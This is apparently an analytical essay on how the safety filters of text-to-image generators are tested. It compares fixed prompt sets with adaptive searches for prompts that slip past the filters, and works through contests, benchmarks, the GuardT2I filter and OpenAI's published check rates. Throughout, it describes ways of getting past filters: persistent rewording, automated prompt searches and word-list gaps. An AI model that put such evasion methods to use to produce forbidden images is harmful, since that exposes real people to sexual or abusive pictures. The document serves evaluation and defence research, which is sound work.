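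Refusal rates for political prompts also vary by language and country. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Chinese about China, 52% of those for Ukraine and 50% of those for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. The researchers tried each prompt at least five times and counted it as refused only if every attempt failed, so these were unlikely to be chance refusals. Because the language changed with the country, it is hard to tell whether the Chinese refusals came from poor handling of the language or from caution about Chinese politics. Google's Imagen 3 refused none of the prompts, and OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused fewer than DALL·E 3.

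Uneven refusals can also protect some people less than others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports some evidence that Meta's generator refused sexualising requests about girls at different rates depending on race. An average refusal rate would hide these differences, so tests of protection need to report results for each group as well as for each class of harm.

### What the results can and cannot support

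Fixed sets are the best tool for comparing systems, since every system gets the same requests. A provider can rerun a set after an update to see whether anything has got worse. A set with many classes can also reveal neglected ones, as one did with PixArt. These advantages depend on the list staying the same, which also causes some of the problems.

Once a set is public, developers can train a filter on its prompts or copy its vocabulary. The filter's score then rises even if it handles new requests no better than before. Zhang and colleagues' word list shows how easy this is, although they built it openly and for research. New prompts help, and Cheng and colleagues designed their method so that others can generate new sets, including sets for a different policy.

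Even fresh prompts cover only the wordings that somebody thought of. In an experiment described in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained several models to refuse to produce pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models refused most of the time when the prompt used the ordinary word, but only one ever refused when the prompt used a rare expression for the same thing. A developer who didn't know that expression could not have measured the gap.

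Judges are another source of error. Zhang and colleagues found that a small vision model recognised 71.0% of the risky pictures when it had only a general definition of each class, and 91.8% when it had a note of what to look for in each picture. For illegal trade, the rate rose from 2.4% to 86.0%. However, someone has to write such a note for every prompt. These rates cover only risky pictures, so they measure the judge's recall but not its false positive rate.

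The judge's false positive rate matters more as systems improve, because most of the pictures it checks are then harmless. Schramowski and colleagues tested their own method for steering the generator away from harmful content. At its strongest setting, the method cut the share of flagged pictures from 39% to 9%, and they believe most of the remaining 9% were false positives. A generator that never made a harmful picture might therefore have scored almost the same with that judge.

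Finally, these tests don't account for users who try again after being blocked. When a system refuses a prompt, the researchers record a success and go on to the next one. But a person who wants the picture can reword the prompt, as members of the Telegram group did with Microsoft Designer. A filter that catches 95% of a fixed set may therefore stop far fewer than 95% of the people who keep trying. To measure that, researchers would have to change the prompts in response to the filter.

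## Tests in which the prompts are searched for

A person who keeps rewording a request needs only one version that works. Testing a filter against such a person means estimating the chance that at least one version gets through, which a fixed prompt set does not measure.

Let f(p) be the probability that prompt p gets past the checks and produces the forbidden picture. A fixed set estimates

average of f(p) over the prompts on the list

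A test with searched prompts starts from goals, which are forbidden pictures that the tester tries to get. The tester may make up to B attempts at each goal, where B is the query budget. The test then estimates

share of goals for which at least one of up to B attempts succeeds

Researchers call both numbers the "attack success rate," which makes them easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues can estimate the first with their 6,432 prompts, but not the second.

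### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |

Under these assumptions, someone could probably get past a filter that stops 99% of forbidden requests in an afternoon of trying. *InGuard* (2026) reports a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% across five open-weight models for a set of checks built into the generator itself. If the remaining 1.2% to 2.1% were a constant chance of failure on each attempt, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts would succeed would be between 45% and 65%. *InGuard* describes better resistance to deliberate rewording as an important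 next step.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Users can learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success. If the first attempt has a 1% chance and the user learns enough from each refusal to add half a percentage point to the next, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 28%, compared with 9.6% without learning. A group that pools its results, like the Telegram group that used Microsoft Designer, learns faster than any of its members would alone.

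Account bans and patched filters lower a user's chance of getting a prompt past moderation. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the service closes an account after 20 attempts, the user has an 18% chance of succeeding before having to open another account. A provider that notices a successful prompt can also block it and similar ones, so what the user has learned may soon stop working.

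Even without learning or bans, an average can mislead because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The average chance per attempt is 1%, but after a hundred attempts at every goal the success rate is still 1%. A conference poster by Yang, Gao and colleagues contains a milder, real example. Against one image filter, the success rate was 22.5% with one picture and 29.1% with four, whereas four independent tries at 22.5% would have given 64%.

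Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, studied the same effect in language models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings for how random the answers were. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one. Two systems with the same score on a single attempt can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand a user who keeps trying.

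### A principle from research on image classifiers

Image recognition researchers encountered this problem years before image generators became popular. They were trying to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier mislabels them. Many published defences stopped every known attack but failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them.

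*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for every proposed defence to face an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. A tester who runs several attacks should score each example by the most successful one, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned this into general guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). To show why random testing is not enough, they describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails, but someone searching for the failure may find it quickly.

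Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For knowledge, they follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. They consider tests with attacks that aren't adapted to the defence to be "of very limited utility".

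Even researchers who accept this advice often test their own defences too weakly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences published at three leading conferences, although the developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate such testing. A good result in a developer's own adaptive test is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

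The comparison with prompt moderation is imperfect. Research on classifiers usually limits the attacker to small changes in a picture, which defines success exactly, but no such limit applies to the wording of a prompt. Many of those attacks also require access to the classifier's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have, so the service may still be safe from its users even if such an attack succeeds. However, a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

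Each defence for image generators still needs to be tested separately. *AEIOU* (2024), which proposes a filter for these generators, notes that resistance to one family of searched prompts does not imply resistance to another.

### Searching by hand: Adversarial Nibbler

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public contest, *Adversarial Nibbler*, in which people searched for prompts that seemed harmless but produced harmful pictures. Between July and October 2023, participants typed prompts into a website that returned up to 12 pictures for each, from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could reword a prompt as often as they liked. They submitted each successful prompt with its picture, and five trained raters judged the pair.

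Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, the median participant tried seven, and one tried about 7,161. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, the median participant would have had a 6.8% chance of succeeding at least once, and the other would have been almost certain to succeed. Eighty-eight people made submissions, and they marked half of these as involving no deliberate attack. Much of the searching therefore consisted of trying prompts and looking at the results, which takes no technical skill.

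Quaye and colleagues also ran a group of proprietary text classifiers on the submitted prompts. The classifiers missed 504 of the 731 prompts the raters considered unsafe, or 69%, and flagged 17% of those the raters considered safe. Image classifiers missed only about 14% of the unsafe pictures. The contest rewarded harmless-looking wording, so the 69% does not estimate how often these text classifiers miss ordinary harmful requests. It is closer to the miss rate for someone who has already discarded the wordings a filter would catch.

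Raters and classifiers agreed that another 657 prompts were safe, yet 64% of these came with a picture that the raters judged unsafe. A filter that judged wording exactly as people do would have let all of them through. People can therefore find safe prompts that produce unsafe pictures, but the 64% doesn't measure how often safe prompts do this, because participants submitted these prompts because of the pictures.

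The contest can't provide a success rate for any one system because participants chose their own goals, had no fixed number of attempts and decided what to submit. Quaye and colleagues also did not break down the results by model.

A filter's score can depend heavily on whether the tester has looked at the filter first. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) compared the I2P prompts with a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts, and the share was almost four times as high for sexual prompts as for hateful ones. Brack and colleagues then kept prompts that had a reasonable chance of producing an inappropriate picture and that the list missed, so by construction the list blocks none of them. Many got through because the list contained a word but not closely related ones, and Brack and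 colleagues conclude that word lists are useful at best as a first step.

### Searching by program: JailbreakDiffBench

Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakDiffBench*, tested filters on saved prompts and then ran automated searches against a complete system. They used 10,000 harmless saved prompts and 5,750 harmful ones. An earlier search program had produced 2,000 of the harmful prompts.

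| Prompt filter | All harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Saved searched prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 13–14% |
| Microsoft Azure | 32.4% | 0.2% | 58–63% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% | 70–71% |
| Google | 75.9% | 9.6% | 77–84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 88–99% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 88–99% |

Most of these filters caught a larger share of the searched prompts (last column) than of the harmful prompts as a whole. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the searched prompts are mainly sexual, and OpenAI's filter caught about 70% of ordinary sexual prompts too. The searched prompts were no harder for that filter because nobody had searched for a way past it. Once saved, the results of a search become a fixed set. The difficult conversations from outside testers that OpenAI used to test GPT-4o's image generator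 are also a fixed set.

For the second part, Jin and colleagues took 400 forbidden requests as goals. They applied five published search methods to seven open-weight generators, with GPT-4o-mini checking the prompts and a trained classifier checking the pictures. A success had to meet four conditions:

1. The new prompt passes the prompt check.
2. The picture passes the image check.
3. A judge finds the picture harmful.
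4. The picture matches the original forbidden request.

The share of prompts that got past both checks ranged from 0.5% to 58.5%, depending on the method and the generator. But when people looked at the pictures, they confirmed success for only 0% to 8.25% of the goals. Two methods got about half or more of their prompts past both checks, yet people confirmed harmful pictures for at most 8% of the goals. Most of the prompts that passed no longer produced anything harmful. The pass rate can therefore greatly overstate the danger, because it is easy to get past a filter by giving up the goal.

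Each confirmed rate comes from one method, and a determined user could try all five, so the low rates don't mean that the system would stop 92% of such users. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the five confirmed rates add up to 25%, so trying every method would have reached between 8% and 25% of the goals, depending on how much the successes overlapped. Longer searches might have reached more.

The rates also don't show how much the searching added. GPT-4o-mini had already missed between 2% and 35% of the harmful prompts in the relevant classes in the first part, which involved no search. To separate the effect of the search from ordinary misses, Jin and colleagues would need to compare these results with a run of the original 400 requests.

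These were research systems that Jin and colleagues assembled from open-weight generators and separate filters. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* leaves for future work both more advanced closed models and requests that combine text with an uploaded picture.

### GuardT2I and the commercial filters

GuardT2I is a good example of a filter whose developers tested it both ways. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *GuardT2I*, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It uses the numbers that the generator's text encoder makes from the prompt, and works in three steps:

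1. A language model translates the numbers back into an ordinary sentence.
2. A word list with 25 entries checks this sentence for openly sexual or violent terms.
3. A separate model compares the sentence with the user's prompt, and GuardT2I blocks the request if they differ too much.

The translation of a harmless prompt is usually almost the same as the original. If a prompt looks harmless but the generator would interpret it as a request for something else, the translation should show the difference. Yang, Gao and colleagues trained the language model on 10 million ordinary image captions, some of them sexual or violent, and needed no examples of evasion. The check takes about 0.06 seconds and runs while the generator is working, so it can stop a picture early without delaying permitted ones. The translation also gives staff a readable reason for each refusal.

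The developers first compared GuardT2I with other filters on six saved sets of harmful prompts, most of them from earlier searches. They set each filter to catch 95% of a set and measured how many harmless prompts it then blocked:

| Filter | Average over six sets | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | 19.3% | 0.4% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27.6% | 0.7% | 59.1% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 49.6% | 5.0% | 95.6% |
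| Microsoft Azure | 62.7% | 1.1% | 98.3% |

GuardT2I did best on average, but a service that refused 19% of harmless requests would be unusable for most purposes. The range of results matters more than the average, because every filter did very well on at least one set of searched prompts and much worse on another. A developer who tested on only one set could have greatly overestimated or underestimated a filter.

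Yang, Gao and colleagues then ran an adaptive test on 100 goals. They gave the search program full knowledge of the generator and GuardT2I, and tried six weightings of its two aims, getting past the filter and producing a sexual or violent picture. As they gave more weight to getting past the filter, the share of prompts that passed rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of passing prompts that produced a forbidden picture fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate was between 9% and 16%. Doubling the length of the search raised the highest rate to 24%.

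This is better evidence than the results on saved prompts because the search targeted GuardT2I itself. The conflict between the two aims also plausibly explains why the filter resisted the search, since bringing a wording closer to its translation makes it harder to catch but less useful to the attacker.

Even so, 16% probably underestimates what this search could do. It is the rate for the best single balance, and a real attacker could try all six on each goal. If each goal were scored by the best attack on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends, the rate would be between 16% and 75%, depending on how much the six balances' successes overlap. The rate also rose to 24% with a longer search, which suggests that the search had not reached its limit. On the other hand, Yang, Gao and colleagues counted any picture that set off Stable Diffusion's own image checker as a success, whether or not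 it matched the goal, and they observed that successful prompts tended to produce poor pictures.

Qi and colleagues later retested GuardT2I alongside SafeGuider, their own filter. GuardT2I missed between 1% and 34% of the harmful prompts, depending on the set. It let through only 27% of the harmless prompts in one collection of captions and 52% in another. Its developers had chosen a setting that was supposed to block 5% of harmless prompts, so either the setting or the harmless prompts must have differed greatly between the two tests. In the same retest, OpenAI's filter let through 99% of the harmless prompts but missed between 26% and 99% of the harmful ones. A ranking based only on harmful prompts would have put GuardT2I far ahead and hidden how often it blocks harmless prompts from ordinary users.

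Qi and colleagues stood to benefit from showing that rival filters were weak, and they counted a filter as beaten whenever a prompt passed, even if the resulting picture was harmless. A fair comparison would need outside testers to put equal effort into defeating each filter.

### What a sound test has to report

A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. Six of them matter most, and the three tests above handled them differently:

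| Condition | Quaye and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Yang, Gao and colleagues (adaptive test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | participants' own, in four classes of harm | 400 listed requests | 100 listed requests |
| Access and knowledge | pictures only, with model names hidden | depends on the search method | full knowledge of generator and filter |
| Query budget | median of 7 prompts, maximum about 7,161 | depends on the search method | standard search, then twice as long |
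| Search adapts | yes, by hand | depends on the search method | yes, to this filter |
| Success must match the goal | no | yes | no |
| Judge | five trained raters | GPT-4o, then people | Stable Diffusion's image checker |

A test of moderation is meaningful only if the rules forbid what it tries to obtain, because fulfilling an acceptable request is not a failure of moderation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests for language models. Among the ten political requests, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. People who relabeled the I2P prompts for Jin and colleagues judged 36% of them harmless or irrelevant.

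Papers can disagree about how much access to a model the same search method needs. *GuardPaint* (2026) evaluates a new defence with the five methods from JailbreakDiffBench and says that all five require only the ability to send queries. Jin and colleagues classify two of them as needing access to a model's internals. To judge whether an ordinary customer could run the same search, a reader needs to know exactly what it used, including any substitute model used to develop the prompts.

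The query budget should count every attempt, including refusals, abandoned wordings and extra pictures from the same wording. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one method for getting forbidden text succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, from which the tester kept the most promising answer, while the second produced one final answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed 98% of the time.

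Testers should therefore also report how often simply repeating a prompt succeeds within the same number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with high randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The five-point gap is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but most of the specialised method's success may have come from trying many times.

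The test report should state whether the searcher knew about the filter and adapted the search to it, and whether the developer changed the filter afterwards. If the filter changed, the old result no longer applies, and the tester has to start a new search against the new version.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a success when OpenAI's filter rates the prompt as safe and another model rates the picture as unsafe, whether or not the picture matches a particular request. This definition is reasonable for a developer who wants to find harmless prompts that produce unsafe pictures, but poor for estimating how often someone could get a sexual picture of a particular classmate, because any sexual picture would count.

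**The judge.** If α is the true success rate, an automatic judge will report on average

recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates can still be 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

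Searching makes false positives a bigger problem, because the judge gets many chances to be wrong about the same goal. Suppose a filter never fails, but the judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless pictures as harmful. If its errors are independent, a search with 100 pictures per goal will report success for 87% of the goals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that common methods of scoring attacks on language models also overstated success, giving much higher rates than human judges did.

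People should therefore check at least the claimed successes, as they did for JailbreakDiffBench, although human raters don't always agree with each other. Participants in Adversarial Nibbler marked 407 of their submissions as stereotypes or bias, but three or more of the five raters chose that label for only three pictures. For categories like this one, the published results should include the raters' level of agreement along with the success rate.

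### Objections to testing this way

A provider that fails to block plain harmful prompts should fix that first, and a fixed set of prompts is enough to reveal the problem. In the Grok case most users simply asked, which supports the argument that searching is a distraction because most misuse is unsophisticated. But persistent users account for more of the harm as the filter improves. Suppose 9,900 people each ask once for a forbidden picture, another 100 each try a hundred times, and every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. About 99 people in the large group succeed and 63 in the small one, so 1% of the users account for 39% of those who get a picture. Persistent users can also share the wording that worked, so people without patience or skill can use it too.

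A second objection is that unlimited searching defeats every filter, so the tests can only show that filters fail. *DiSCO* (2026), which proposes a defence, concedes that no defence is exhaustive. Carlini and colleagues accept the point about unlimited attackers and conclude that a threat model has to limit them. Tests with a limit can measure how much effort each success takes, which can differ a great deal between filters. In the longer search against GuardT2I, each goal took about half an hour on a data-centre processor and 24% succeeded, or about two hours of computing per success. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance from 69 to 693. Many people, though not all, will give up, and the provider has ten times as many attempts in which to notice the rest.

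A single success rate is less useful than a curve that shows the rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. A provider can compare the curve with the number of attempts it allows before it reviews an account. The curve also shows when further work on the filter stops being worthwhile, because someone with the skill and hardware for a long search can often run an open-weight model without a filter instead.

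The objection that publication helps attackers is harder to dismiss, and researchers have responded to it in different ways. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, archives successful prompts so that others can reproduce results and build defences faster. Quaye and colleagues released their prompts but withheld the results for each model, partly to avoid advertising the weaknesses of particular systems. They also expected providers to change their filters during the contest, which would have made a ranking of the models unreliable.

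Kerckhoffs' principle is a reason to be open about how a filter works, because a filter that depends on a secret design will fail once somebody works the design out. It doesn't require anyone to publish a list of prompts that currently work. Such a list saves attackers the search, while other researchers mostly need the goals, the budget, the success rate and enough detail to judge whether the search was serious. Testers can give the working prompts to the provider first and release them, if at all, after the provider has had time to respond. By then the prompts are less useful to attackers, but also less useful for testing, so the next tester will have to search again.

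## What providers' own tests show

Unlike outsiders, a provider can generate the picture for a request that its filter would have refused and see whether the refusal would have prevented any harm. It can also test each check separately, while a customer sees only a picture or an error message. OpenAI publishes the most detailed results of this kind in the system cards for its image models.

### Two checks measured on the same pictures

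Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its policies, covering every class of harm it tracks. The generator made a picture from each prompt. A grading model classified each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it counted as a violation. OpenAI then worked out which violating pictures each of its two checks, one on prompts and one on images, would have stopped. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode.

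| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, recall was 77.2% for the prompt check, 87.3% for the image check, and 96.1% for the two together. In thinking mode, recall was lower, at 47.8%, 76.9% and 87.5% respectively.

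With only the prompt check, the service would have shown users 156 violating pictures in standard mode and 242 in thinking mode. With only the image check, it would have shown 87 and 107. The image check was therefore more effective, but the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check missed in standard mode and 49 of the 107 it missed in thinking mode.

Two checks work best together when they fail on different pictures. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of pictures missed by both would be

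misses by the prompt check × misses by the image check / violating pictures

If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 20 pictures in standard mode (156 × 87 / 685) and about 56 in thinking mode (242 × 107 / 464). The actual numbers were 27 and 58. If the prompt check had missed every picture that the image check missed, they would have been 87 and 107. The failures were therefore nearly unrelated, and the small excess in standard mode may be partly chance.

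A violating picture that gets past the first check is only slightly more likely than other violating pictures to get past the second, which is good news for a provider that uses both. But the two checks may not fail independently against someone who searches for a prompt that gets past both.

The 77.2% may also understate what checks on the request can do. OpenAI attributes the 598 pictures caught by the image check to its safety reasoning model. That model also reads the text and any uploads before the generator starts, so the prompt check in this test was probably only the first-stage classifiers. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the reasoning model would have stopped based on the request alone.

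### Why thinking mode has lower recall but a similar result

OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, yet the prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8% in thinking mode. This is probably because the generator changed, not because the filter got worse. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, and this probably works best on openly forbidden requests, which are also the easiest for a filter to catch.

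To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 100 prompts each produce a violating picture, and that 80 are open requests and 20 are subtle ones. If the filter catches all the open requests and none of the subtle ones, its recall is 80%. A new generator then makes safe pictures from 72 of the open requests. Only 8 open and 20 subtle requests still produce violating pictures, so the same filter's recall falls to 29%. It misses 20 violating pictures in both cases.

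OpenAI's results look much like this. For every 3,112 pictures, thinking mode made about 208 violating ones, compared with 685 in standard mode, but the number missed by both checks was 26 instead of 27. The final rate is the share of pictures that violate the rules multiplied by the share of those that both checks miss:

- standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

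The checks would therefore have blocked nearly all the violating pictures that thinking mode avoided. Users still benefit, because they get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. Thinking mode also makes the service less dependent on any single check. With the prompt check alone, violating pictures shown to users would have made up 3.5% of all pictures in thinking mode, compared with 5.0% in standard mode.

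The difference between 0.87% and 0.84% is too small to mean anything. With only 27 misses, the standard-mode rate has a range of roughly 0.6% to 1.3% from sampling error alone. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced so few violating pictures. Repeated runs of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the 6,944 pictures are less informative than the same number from different prompts.

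### What could be wrong with the 27

The count of missed pictures depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of the acceptable pictures as unacceptable, that would be about 24 pictures. If the checks had correctly let those through, nearly all of the 27 apparent failures would be the grader's mistakes.

The grader could also have overlooked violating pictures. If it missed 10% of them, about 76 would be missing from the count. If the checks missed all of those too, the true number of failures would be about 103, or 3.3% of the pictures. Such shared errors are plausible if the grader and the filters are similar models trained on the same policies. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes on kinds of pictures that the model consistently misunderstands. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the grader with human reviewers.

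OpenAI also changed what it counts as a failure. It used to check whether an image matched a category on its list of forbidden content, and now it assesses the "real harmful-output risk". The new measure is closer to what matters, but results from before and after the change are hard to compare. For example, a cartoon sword fight might have counted as violence before and be judged harmless now.

Finally, the test measured recall but not wrong refusals, so a filter that refused every request would have scored 100%. Although the prompts were hostile, 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures made in standard mode were acceptable, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the checks would have blocked. Some of those refusals would be reasonable, since a user who openly asks for something forbidden can expect to be refused even if the generator would have drawn something acceptable.

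### Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI tested two versions of its next model, called Sunburst and Flare, on another set of hostile prompts, with Images 2.0 as the baseline. An unsafe picture was shown for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

OpenAI also gave results for each class of harm. The second and third columns below are for Sunburst and come from adding the unsafe pictures that the checks blocked to those that users would have seen.

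| Class | Prompts that produced an unsafe picture | Share of those blocked | Shown: Sunburst | Shown: Flare | Shown: Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.6% | 99% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 12.3% | 97% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 16.9% | 96% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 23.4% | 95% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
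| Political | 9.6% | 96% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 27.1% | 94% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 13.1% | 78% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 25.5% | 94% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 23.0% | 95% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The generator itself produced unsafe pictures for about nine in ten of the sexual prompts, so the service depended on its checks to stop them. The checks worked very well, which suggests that sexual content is fairly easy to recognise.

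The checks did much worse on wrongdoing. The generator made an unsafe picture from only 13.1% of those prompts, but the checks let through more than a fifth of the results. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that these pictures look ordinary and the harm lies in what a diagram teaches or what somebody plans to do with the image, so a filter that is good at detecting nudity and blood would not help much.

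Most of the differences between the models amount to a few pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each class, but it can be estimated from the percentages. For sexual content, the smallest set that fits the percentages has 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture shown for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. For extremism, the smallest set has only 39 prompts, so Sunburst could have a true failure rate of several per cent despite its perfect score.

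OpenAI checked the differences with a McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. No difference in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, either overall or within a class. OpenAI concludes that the new models are on par with the old one or better. The results support "on par" for unsafe pictures shown, and the only significant improvements were in how often the generator made a safe picture in the first place, such as 77.0% of the time for Sunburst and 75.2% for Images 2.0.

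In the September baseline, Images 2.0 showed users an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the prompts, about twice the 0.87% in April's standard-mode test. Its generator made unsafe pictures only slightly more often, for 24.7% of the prompts, up from 22.0%. The share of unsafe pictures that the checks missed rose proportionally more, from 3.9% to 6.6%. The overall percentages are consistent with a set of about 2,200 prompts, and at that size the difference between 0.87% and 1.64% is unlikely to be due to chance.

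The September prompts may have been harder, though OpenAI could also have changed the grader or the configuration of the safeguards. OpenAI warns that the findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and to the configurations it tested. On the same prompts, the newer model, Sunburst, did at least as well as Images 2.0, even though its September figure of 1.09% looks worse than the 0.87% reported for Images 2.0 in April.

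The September results don't separate the prompt check from the image check, even though OpenAI had just replaced the prompt classifiers with a language model that applies its policies. The April test gives the recall of the old prompt check, but OpenAI has not published the recall of the new one.

### What refusing costs

OpenAI (2025) reported wrong refusals more openly. When it tested GPT-4o's image generator on the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's own refusals cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrong refusals by 8.5.

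If half of these conversations contained acceptable requests and the rate of unsafe results covers all the conversations, then among 1,000 conversations the refusals would prevent 16 unsafe outcomes and about 43 refusals would be wrong, which is fewer than three wrong refusals for each unsafe outcome prevented. If nearly all the requests were acceptable, the ratio would be just over five to one. Either ratio seems reasonable for preventing sexual pictures of real people, but is harder to justify for preventing mildly insulting caricatures.

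The same refusals raised the rate of wrong refusals on everyday prompts by only 0.3 percentage points, but that increase applies to far more requests.

### From rates to counts

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave the company's output in September as more than 3 billion images a week. By November, OpenAI was reporting 4 billion. To turn a failure rate into a number of pictures, one also needs to know how many requests are hostile, which OpenAI has not published. With each image treated as one request, the calculation is

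unsafe pictures a week = images a week × share of hostile requests × failure rate

The table uses 4 billion images a week and three invented shares. The failure rate with all checks is Sunburst's 1.09%. The rate with the prompt check alone is the 5.0% from April's standard-mode test, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| Share of hostile requests | Hostile requests a week | Unsafe pictures shown, all checks | Unsafe pictures shown, prompt check alone |
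|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | about 4,400 | about 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | about 44,000 | about 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 million | about 440,000 | about 2 million |

The estimates vary by a factor of 100 because nobody outside the company knows the share of hostile requests. Even the lowest estimate with all checks in place is more than 200,000 pictures a year. A filter with a failure rate of about 1% can therefore perform well and still leave many people harmed.

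The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok equals about 1.9 million sexualised pictures a week. At a failure rate of 1.09%, more than 4% of all requests to OpenAI would have to be hostile to produce that many unsafe pictures. The two counts measure different things because the Grok estimate includes swimwear that OpenAI may permit, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that enforcing ordinary rules makes a large difference.

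Real hostile requests also differ from the ones OpenAI wrote. The failure rate may be lower for people who ask plainly and give up after a refusal, and higher for those who keep trying new wordings.

The calculation leaves out unsafe pictures that nobody asked for. If one ordinary request in 100,000 produced one, that would add about 40,000 a week, nearly as many as in the middle row of the table. To estimate that rate to within about 20%, OpenAI would need a random sample of around 10 million pictures, which would contain about 100 unsafe ones. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable picture in 1,000 would add 10,000 false alarms to those 100. The difficulty of measuring such a low rate helps explain why providers test with hostile prompts, which produce enough violating pictures to count.

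Growth can cancel out better filtering. If the share of hostile requests stays the same, going from 3 billion to 4 billion images a week raises the number of unsafe pictures by a third. If September's failure rates are accurate, replacing Images 2.0 with Sunburst over the same period would still lower the total by about 11%, but the total would rise by about 15% with Flare.

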